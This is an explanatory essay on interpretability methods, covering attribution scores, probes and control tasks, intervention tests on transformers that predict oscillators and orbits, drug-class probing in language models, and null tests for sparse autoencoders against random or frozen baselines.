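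The problem with capped outputs also arises outside chemistry. Whenever an output has levelled off, its slope is a poor guide to which inputs produced it. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging slopes along a path from a baseline to the input, but it can then pick up effects that exist only on the path. How often this happens depends on the network.

The ranking of attribution methods on one network does not carry over to another. Matuszek and colleagues also set the weights of a more conventional type of graph network, which adds signals together where their main design multiplies them. This network detects whether a molecule contains both a fluorine and a carbonyl group, and it made no errors on about a million molecules. The average AUROC of integrated gradients was 0.71 on this network, down from 0.999 on the main design with the capped readout, while GNNExplainer's rose from 0.54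 to 0.71. The plain gradient had the highest average, 0.79, but it ranked all the atoms correctly in only 3 of 9,999 molecules.

The way the network represents oxygen explains part of the drop. It codes oxygen as a list of zeros, and an oxygen atom matters only because it receives a signal from the carbon. The baseline is also zero, so the oxygen's values don't change along the path, and integrated gradients assigns it no attribution even though the carbonyl group would not exist without the oxygen.

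The same network casts doubt on one of the failures in B-XAIC, where methods highlighted atoms in molecules without the pattern. This almost never happened on WOMBAT's main detectors, because their signals multiply and one missing part usually reduces the result to zero. In the network that adds signals, a molecule with fluorine but no carbonyl group gets a higher output than a molecule with neither, though still too low for a "yes". A faithful method should highlight that fluorine, but the outlier check would then mark the highlight as wrong. Integrated gradients passed the check for only 15% of molecules on this network. The trained networks in B-XAIC may also respond to partial matches, in which case some of the false alarms describe those networks accurately.

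## If a physical quantity can be read from a model's activations, does the model use it?

Attribution scores describe a network's inputs. To find out what the network computes from those inputs, researchers often train a probe on its activations. Even if a probe recovers a planet's distance from the Sun, the orbit forecaster may not use that distance, let alone apply Newton's law of gravitation.

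### How a probe works and how its score can mislead

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews how researchers use probes and what has gone wrong. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on a few thousand inputs and stores the activations $a$ at one layer. The researcher also needs the true value $q$ of the quantity for each input, which a simulator can supply. A linear probe predicts

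$$\hat q=w\cdot a+b,$$

with $w$ and $b$ chosen to minimise the squared error on part of the data. On the rest, the usual score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(q-\hat q)^2}{\sum(q-\bar q)^2},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If the quantity is a category, the score is the probe's accuracy.

A high probe score can mislead in three ways. The probe may have learned to compute the quantity rather than read it from the activations. The quantity may be so easy to compute from the raw input that a probe could recover it from almost any network's activations. The network may also encode the quantity without using it.

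### How much of the score comes from the probe?

A probe is itself a trained model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input. They proposed *control tasks* to measure this ability.

In their main example, a probe reads a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on, with 45 possible tags) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

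| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes did equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units also got 92.8% of the arbitrary tags right, so it could have reached much of its score on the real tags by memorising which tag each word usually has. Reducing the number of hidden units made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably make it more selective.

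A biologist could build a similar control for a DNA model by assigning a random amino acid to each of the 64 codons (the three-base units of the genetic code). This is harder for an orbit because continuous coordinates rarely repeat exactly, so there is no fixed item to attach a random label to. Belinkov raises the same difficulty for properties of whole sentences.

Another, more basic problem with control tasks is that accuracy on the random tags depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations, as well as on the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) ran a control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. If accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same for both models. Instead, it fell from 48.8% on GPT-2 to 35.8% on the copy for a linear probe, and from 69.6% to 45.7% for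 a larger probe.

This can reverse a comparison between probes. The team's own method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag, had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model. But it also learned the least on the random copy, where it got 13.1% of the real tags right, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. Selectivity is still a useful warning when a large probe can learn almost anything, but it does not cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the network's.

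### Was the quantity already in the input?

A planet's distance from the Sun is $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. If planets are spread evenly around the Sun, a linear probe on the raw coordinates has an $R^2$ of about 0, because the distance is the same on opposite sides. A small neural network can learn the formula from the coordinates, so if a neural-network probe finds the distance in the forecaster's activations, the probe may have computed it. If a linear probe succeeds on the activations but fails on the coordinates, the forecaster has at least transformed the coordinates.

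That transformation may not come from training. A network with random weights also computes many nonlinear functions of the coordinates, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate the distance, so the researcher should run the same probe on an untrained network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe got 96.3% of the real tags right on an untrained network, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers.

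A linear probe reached 89.6% on Li and colleagues' trained GPT-2 but only 38.8% on their random copy. This result probably differs from Hewitt and Liang's because Hewitt and Liang randomised only the layers that combine words and kept ELMo's trained representation of each single word, while Li and colleagues randomised the whole model. Reports of probe results should state which parts of the baseline were random.

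Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Many prefer linear probes, but Belinkov cites an argument by Tiago Pimentel and others that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That is true, but activations cannot contain more information about a quantity than the input they were computed from. How easily the quantity can be read is a more useful measure of what the network has done with its input. This measure depends on the probe, so the researcher should fix the probe's type and size in advance or report scores for a range of sizes.

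### Encoded but unused

None of these baselines can show that the network uses what the probe found. The researcher trains the probe after the network, and the probe's score does not measure anything about the network's output. Belinkov and two colleagues tested this by training networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

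One way to test for use is to remove the quantity. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a-(a\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

which deletes the direction that the probe reads. The researcher then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the process until linear probes fail. If the network's own task now goes worse, it may have relied on the quantity. Yanai Elazar and others did this with a language model and found that properties with high probe scores did not always matter much when removed. In an earlier experiment by Mario Giulianelli and others, adjusting activations with the help of a probe made a language model better at matching verbs to their subjects. Some readable properties are used and some aren't, so a claim of use needs an intervention.

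### An oscillator and three possible algorithms

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, asked which algorithm a transformer uses to predict a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. Its position $x$ follows

$$\ddot x+2\gamma\dot x+\omega_0^2x=0,$$

where $\omega_0$ is the natural frequency and $\gamma$ the damping. In the main experiment there is no damping. The team generated 5,000 series of 65 time steps with different frequencies, starting points and step lengths $\Delta t$. They trained 25 small transformers, from one to five layers deep, to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones.

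If $v$ is the velocity, the equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{bmatrix}x\\v\end{bmatrix}=A\begin{bmatrix}x\\v\end{bmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-\omega_0^2&-2\gamma\end{bmatrix}.$$

The transformer never sees $A$ or $\Delta t$, so it has to infer what it needs from the earlier points. The team considered three standard numerical methods, each of which needs a different intermediate quantity:

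| Method | How it finds the next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Weighted sum of several past states and their rates of change | $A\Delta t$ |
| Taylor expansion | Multiplies the present state by $1+A\Delta t+\frac{(A\Delta t)^2}{2!}+\dots$, cut off after a few terms | $(A\Delta t)^j$ |
| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the present state by $e^{A\Delta t}$ | $e^{A\Delta t}$ |

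Take $\omega_0=1$, a starting state of $x=1$ and $v=0$, and a time step of a quarter of a period, $\Delta t=\pi/2$. The mass should pass through the centre at full speed, so the right answer is $(0,-1)$. The matrix exponential is

$$e^{A\Delta t}=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\Delta t&\sin\Delta t\\-\sin\Delta t&\cos\Delta t\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

which gives exactly $(0,-1)$. A Taylor expansion up to the third power gives about $(-0.23,-0.92)$. For a step of 0.1 the two methods agree to five decimal places. The training data included steps as long as a full period, so a network that relied on an approximation for short steps would often be wrong.

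### Four criteria for use

The team first worked out its criteria on an easier task, predicting $y=wx$ from earlier pairs of $x$ and $y$, where the intermediate is $w$. A network can solve even this task without computing $w$. Given one known pair $(x_1,y_1)$, it can find $y_2$ as $(x_2/x_1)\,y_1$ instead of computing $w=y_1/x_1$ and multiplying by $x_2$.

According to the criteria, if a network uses a method:

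1. A probe can read the method's intermediate from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance of some hidden state (the list of activations at one point in the network).
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

To check the third criterion, the team used a *reverse probe*, which predicts the hidden state from the intermediate. They call a high score weak causal evidence because, they argue, a network is unlikely to devote a hidden state to a quantity it doesn't use. But the evidence is still correlational, since this test doesn't intervene on the network.

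Reverse probes also provide a way to intervene. The two-sensor example from earlier shows why the direction of the fit matters. Suppose two activations are $x_1=z+\eta$ and $x_2=\eta$, where $z$ is the quantity of interest. The best probe for reading $z$ has weights $(1,-1)$. But when $z$ changes from $-1$ to $1$, the activations change by $(2,0)$, because $x_2$ contains only interference. Moving the activations along the probe's weights would create a state that the network never produces on its own. A reverse probe finds the right direction, $(1,0)$.

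Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, encountered the same problem in language models. They trained probes to distinguish activations that produce a correct answer when patched into another run from activations that don't. To intervene, they built directions from the averages of the two groups instead of using the probes' weights, because a probe's weights need not point from one group to the other.

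To test the fourth criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a hidden state with the reverse probe's reconstruction of it, which keeps only what the intermediate can explain. They then checked whether the network still predicted the oscillator's motion. The table gives the results for the undamped oscillator.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score ($R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
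| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of a hidden state's variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential did best on every criterion, and its errors after the replacement were about a tenth of the other methods'. The team then recomputed the intermediates for a different time step or frequency and inserted the resulting hidden states. In the two networks they show in detail, the predictions followed the altered value most closely with the matrix exponential's intermediates.

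### How far does this single out one method?

All three intermediates scored fairly well, although a network presumably does not run three algorithms at once. Without damping, they are closely related:

$$(A\Delta t)^3=-(\omega_0\Delta t)^2\,A\Delta t,\qquad e^{A\Delta t}=\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)\,I+\frac{\sin(\omega_0\Delta t)}{\omega_0}A,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. All three depend on the same two numbers, $\omega_0$ and $\Delta t$, so a network that encodes one partly encodes the others. The team confirmed this by generating artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. The other two methods then got probe and variance scores close to those in the real networks, so the scores of 0.66 and 0.67 may be by-products.

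The same reasoning applies to methods that the team did not consider. For evenly spaced measurements without damping, each position follows exactly from the previous two:

$$x_{n+1}=2\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)\,x_n-x_{n-1}.$$

With a time step of a sixth of a period, $2\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)=1$. Starting from 1 and 0.5, the formula correctly gives $-0.5$ and then $-1$. A network that worked this way would need only $\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)$, which appears twice in the matrix exponential, so it could pass the interventions for the matrix exponential without computing that matrix. The high probe score for the full matrix is some evidence against this alternative, but a proper comparison would include the alternative as a fourth candidate. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the networks likely use the matrix exponential and accept that the networks may also use other methods.

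The interventions also had to meet only a low standard, which was to beat guessing, meaning always predicting the average of the data. After the replacement, 7 of the 25 networks did no better than that. In the easier task, $y=wx$, the team tried to make each network behave as if $w$ were 0.5. This fully worked in 4 of 25 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. Where it did not fully work, the network may have used a different method, or the intervention may have missed the right place. Nobody can tell which, because the team developed its criteria on trained networks whose algorithm was unknown. Testing the criteria on transformers with a planted algorithm, such as those in InterpBench, would show how often they lead to the right conclusion.

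With damping, the evidence mostly disappears. The probe score for the matrix exponential fell from 0.84 to 0.54, close to the multistep method's 0.51, and the three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance of any hidden state. The team had shortened the time steps so that the motion would not die out too soon, and shorter steps make approximate methods nearly as accurate as the exact one. They suggest that the networks may use a method outside their list, or that predicting a fading oscillation requires less precision. The positive result therefore covers small transformers with one attention head, noiseless data and no damping.

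### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The harmonic-oscillator study tests whether a network uses a known quantity in the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask whether a network that has learned to predict a system falls back on the system's laws when it has to learn something new about it. Their *inductive bias probe* fine-tunes the network on many small, artificial tasks and examines how it extrapolates. (It shares only the name with the probes described so far, because it never looks at activations.)

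In one of their simpler examples, a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and at each step moves right, moves left or stays. A network reads the moves and learns to predict legal next moves. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position, so they share the same *state*. The team then invents a new task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled sequences. If the network relies on the position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place.

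Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after sequence $x$ and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The probe measures

$$R=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$
$$D_{\text{IB}}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big),$$

averaged over many datasets and rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 would treat equal states alike but could not tell different ones apart. A transformer whose predicted moves were always legal scored only 0.48 on $R$ and 0.68 on $D_{\text{IB}}$. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

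For orbits, the team trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Here the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the team measured how similar the transformer's predictions were for pairs of orbits, then compared this with the same measure for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. Across 100 small tasks, the transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

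They then tested a quantity from Newton's law directly. The gravitational force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. The team fine-tuned the transformer on the true force vectors at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 systems, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force and ran *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. One of the resulting formulas was

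$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)).$$

This formula contains neither the distance nor the other mass. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples and never found Newton's law. With the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law all five times.

The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem for the team's suggestion that the transformer behaves as if it followed a different law for each sample. All five samples were drawn at random from the same test set and given to the same fine-tuned network, so there is no reason to expect the network to treat them differently. A formula search always returns a formula, and results that vary this much between samples suggest that no short formula fitted the predictions well. The experiment shows that the predicted forces do not follow Newton's law, but it does not show what they follow instead.

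### Is the training or the test to blame?

Some of the failure could come from the training data. Gravity pulls harder on a heavy planet than on a light one, but the heavy planet is also harder to accelerate, so its mass cancels out of its motion around a much heavier star. A network given only positions cannot work out the planet's mass, which it needs to calculate the force, even if it applies Newton's laws perfectly.

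Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. They rescaled the force vectors within each system, which removes the mass, and in the larger experiment they included two labelled points from every test system in the training data. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses. The new transformer did no better, and the search returned $F\propto m_1/e^r$, so the missing masses cannot be the whole explanation.

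The binning of the coordinates may also matter. The team divided the range from $-50$ to $50$ astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 units wide. Over one week, the Sun's pull changes the Earth's displacement by about 0.0145 units, or one bin. For Jupiter, the change is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. In the half of the data with weekly measurements, the effect of the force on a distant planet therefore appears only over many steps. The other half has measurements every six months, and over that interval the effect on Jupiter spans more than 20 bins, so binning did not hide the force altogether. The team had tried continuous coordinates but found that bins worked better.

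The training objective does little to make the network represent forces. Kepler could predict planetary positions from ellipses long before Newton explained why the orbits were elliptical. When the team ran the same kind of test on the board game Othello, networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, and the differences between such boards do not matter for predicting the next legal move. Orbital data can be enough to recover the law of gravity if the network's design supplies the rest of the physics. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Pablo Lemos and others, who did this with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

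The inductive bias probe is also open to question. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 on $R$ and 0.62 on $D_{\text{IB}}$, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to report which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Training had taught the network something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. They report a correlation between probe scores and performance on three such tasks, but without its sign. Of the five trained networks, a basic recurrent network had the best summary score in their main text, $R/(1-D_{\text{IB}})$, but the lowest accuracy on all three tasks.

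The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. Reducing it from 500 to 10 raised the trained transformer's $R$ in Othello from 0.58 to 0.86 and lowered its $D_{\text{IB}}$ from 0.85 to 0.36.

The oracle shows that it is possible to pass the orbital test given the true state. But a transformer that computes the state internally might still fail, because fine-tuning might fit a few labels by using other activations. The missing control is a transformer known to compute masses, positions and velocities. If that transformer also failed after fine-tuning, the test would be flawed.

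The team also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data included Newton's law. They gave each model an orbit of 450 points and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining points were poor. The experiment was small and the models have since been replaced, but it suggests that a model can know a law without recognising where it applies.

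A network can pass an intervention test and fail a fine-tuning test, or the reverse. Interventions could show that an orbit forecaster uses the star's mass and the planet's distance at every step, yet it might still extrapolate badly after fine-tuning on a few force labels. Or it might encode the distance without using it to forecast, and fine-tuning could then draw on that encoding to predict forces. Neither team ran the other's test on its own networks. Someone auditing a forecaster mainly needs to know what it uses now, but someone who hopes to apply it to new problems or learn a law from it also needs to know how it extrapolates.

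### Drug classes in medical language models

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, combined probes with activation patching to find out how language models represent classes of drugs. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical one. The models were right 90% and 92% of the time, respectively, when asked which of two compounds belonged to a given class.

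The team trained linear probes to tell apart pairs of opposite classes, such as adrenergic alpha-agonists, which activate a receptor, and alpha-antagonists, which block it. Probes on the sum of the activations at the class name's tokens were almost perfect at every layer. Probes on single tokens did much worse, so the team concluded that the meaning of a class is spread over several tokens.

The raw-input baseline suggests a simpler explanation. Probes on the summed activations already had the highest possible score before the first layer, where each token's activations depend only on the token itself. Every prompt about agonists contained the same class name, so its sum was essentially the same each time, and the probe only had to separate two sums. It would presumably have done as well with any two different names, whatever they meant. Single tokens scored poorly because both names begin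 with "adrenergic alpha" and these models process text from left to right, so the activations at those words cannot depend on the ending that follows.

For the patching experiment, the team used pairs of questions with the same two compounds but different classes. The right answer was ergotamine when the class was "vasoconstrictor agents" and the other compound when it was "bronchoconstrictor agents". The team patched activations from one run into the other, and an effect of 1 again means a complete switch. Patching at the class name had a strong effect in roughly the first ten layers. With windows of about ten MLP layers, the largest average effect was 0.76 at the class name, close to the 0.80 at the last token of the prompt.

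These interventions show that the answer depends on activations at the class name. In the earliest layers, however, copying those activations is almost the same as replacing the word in the question, and the models' accuracy had already shown that they take the class into account. Patching had the strongest effect in the middle of the name. In earlier studies of general facts, the last token mattered most, so the team speculates that drug classes involve a different mechanism. In the example, though, the last word is "agents" in both questions, so patching its activations can only transfer information the model has already copied there from earlier words.

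The patches also changed more than the probes measured, because they replaced all the activations at a token rather than only the difference between agonists and antagonists. To match the two tests more closely, a researcher could train the probe on some descriptions of the two classes and test it on others with different wording, such as "drugs that block alpha receptors". The researcher could then change only the part of the activations that separates the classes and check whether the model switches from a drug that activates the receptor to one that blocks it.

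## Do sparse features and circuits beat random ones?

A researcher who trains a probe decides beforehand which quantity to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit searches produce many more candidates. One SAE can return more than 70,000 features, and even a small network contains a huge number of possible circuits, so a few will look meaningful by luck. To check for this, a researcher can run the same method on a network that has learned nothing. If the findings there are just as convincing, the findings on the trained network are no evidence that it learned anything.

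*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this null test to attribution methods. The researchers gave image classifiers random weights, and some saliency maps, which show attribution scores as a picture, still looked plausible. A method that mostly traces outlines could produce such a map, because the outlines are in the photograph whatever the network computes.

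*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The signal in some parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

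The paper turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and let $T_b$ be the score on the $b$-th of $B$ copies with randomised weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies with }T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, $\hat p=4/101\approx0.04$. If none do, $\hat p=1/101\approx0.01$. Twenty copies are enough to get $\hat p$ below 0.05, but only if the trained network beats them all.

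A probe can beat guessing and still fail the test. Linear probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model encodes where places are. Its random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers ended with a clearly higher $R^2$ than the random ones. If the embeddings had been random too, the test could not have separated what the layers add from what the embeddings already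 contain.

If a finding fails a null test, its score is not evidence of learning. The finding may still be true, because an untrained network also transforms its input, and a method may describe that transformation accurately.

### Features from untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the null test on SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

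- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a copy with all the weights redrawn at random, with the same average and spread as the trained ones
- a copy with random weights but the trained embeddings
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received fresh random noise in place of its embedding.

The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. For each one, a larger language model read passages that strongly activated the feature and described the feature. The model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

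For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, so trained and randomised versions were harder to tell apart by score as model size increased.

Single-token features probably explain much of the overlap. A feature that is active only on the word "nature" is easy to describe and easy to check, and a network needs no training to produce one, as long as it keeps different words apart. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

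$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

The entropy of the tokens a feature responds to is 0 bits if it responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features depend more on context. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. This simple token-based measure therefore showed a difference that the description score did not.

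In a forum discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, defenders of SAEs made much the same point. One noted that all the random-network features sampled in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Another quoted a control that Anthropic researchers ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Those researchers also found many single-token features but could not make sense of the rest, and concluded that training creates structure beyond the distribution of words. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier chess study in which SAEs recovered far more structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

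These replies defend the features but not the score, because an average over features is not very informative if easy ones dominate it. In a chemistry network, the equivalent of a single-token feature would be a feature active on every nitrogen atom. A chemist could name it correctly and learn nothing, because the element is already in the input.

### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Comparing trained and random networks cannot show whether an SAE finds the right features, because nobody knows the right features of a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with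 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time. These settings matched the data, which made the test easier for the SAEs.

The usual measure of an SAE is *explained variance*, the $R^2$ of its reconstruction. The team also measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest SAE feature.

When all the true features were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features, so missing information doesn't explain why the other three failed.

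In real networks, some features are much rarer than others. When the team made the frequencies uneven, each of the four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Rare mechanisms are therefore hard to discover this way, because a feature that hardly ever occurs contributes little to the average error.

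Reconstruction can still be useful for ranking SAEs. The team also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated with one another, at two settings each. Ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gave almost the same order as ranking them by recovery. But high explained variance did not guarantee good recovery. One SAE explained 89% of the variance, while the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.49.

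### Trained features against frozen ones

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by restricting what part of an SAE can learn. An SAE's *encoder* determines when each feature is active, and its *decoder* holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In the *frozen decoder* baseline, the decoder keeps its random starting directions. In the *frozen encoder* baseline, the encoder keeps its random starting weights and learns only the threshold above which each feature becomes active. In the *soft-frozen decoder* baseline, the decoder's directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

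They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction:

- *Interpretability*: a language model describes a feature, then judges from the description which of 100 passages activate it. Guessing scores 0.5.
- *Sparse probing*: the tester picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies new ones. Guessing again scores 0.5.
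- *Causal editing*: the tester copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

In the paper's headline comparisons, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. The scores are 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

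| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline came close to the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder nearly matched it on probing but did much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing but did worse on probing.

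The soft-frozen decoder, which has the best results, is much less random than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $f$ a true feature at right angles to it. The direction $0.8\,r+0.6\,f$ has a similarity of 0.8 with $r$, which the constraint allows, and 0.6 with $f$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx0.02$. A soft-frozen feature can therefore learn a great deal about $f$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature is almost certainly out of reach of every starting direction, but their calculation covers only features that the decoder could match exactly. Tightening the constraint to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with $f$, and it lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

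Both decoder baselines also have a freely trained encoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the feature's description depends on that activity, so it is unsurprising that soft-frozen features were easy to describe. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for descriptions, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better than the frozen one in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The baselines as a group therefore don't fully match trained SAEs. On probing, however, the best of the 73,728 features in an SAE whose decoder kept its random directions still predicted a concept almost as well as the best trained feature. With that many features, some will correlate with almost any concept, so a researcher who reports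 the one that best predicts toxicity should compare it with the best feature from a frozen SAE rather than with chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Can the benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures, in part by running each test five times on the same SAE and changing only the random seed. For single-feature probing, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, but the threshold is only a rough guide here because Korznikov and colleagues trained different SAEs and averaged over three seeds.

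A useful test should also give higher scores as an SAE trains, but scores on two of the six fell during training when 500 features were deleted. One, *spurious correlation removal*, deletes the features linked to a misleading cue and measures how much less biased a probe becomes. The other, *targeted probe perturbation*, deletes the features that matter most to one class and checks whether probes for the other classes still work.

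Chanin then used SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 known features, to check whether SAEs that recover the true features better also score higher on the tests. The table gives the rank correlation between test score and recovery across the SAEs, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| Test | With few features | With many features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
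| Spurious correlation removal (10 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but its scores saturate. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE classified single known features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between true and learned features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In the spurious correlation removal test, at the usual setting of 10 features, an artificial SAE built from the exact true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

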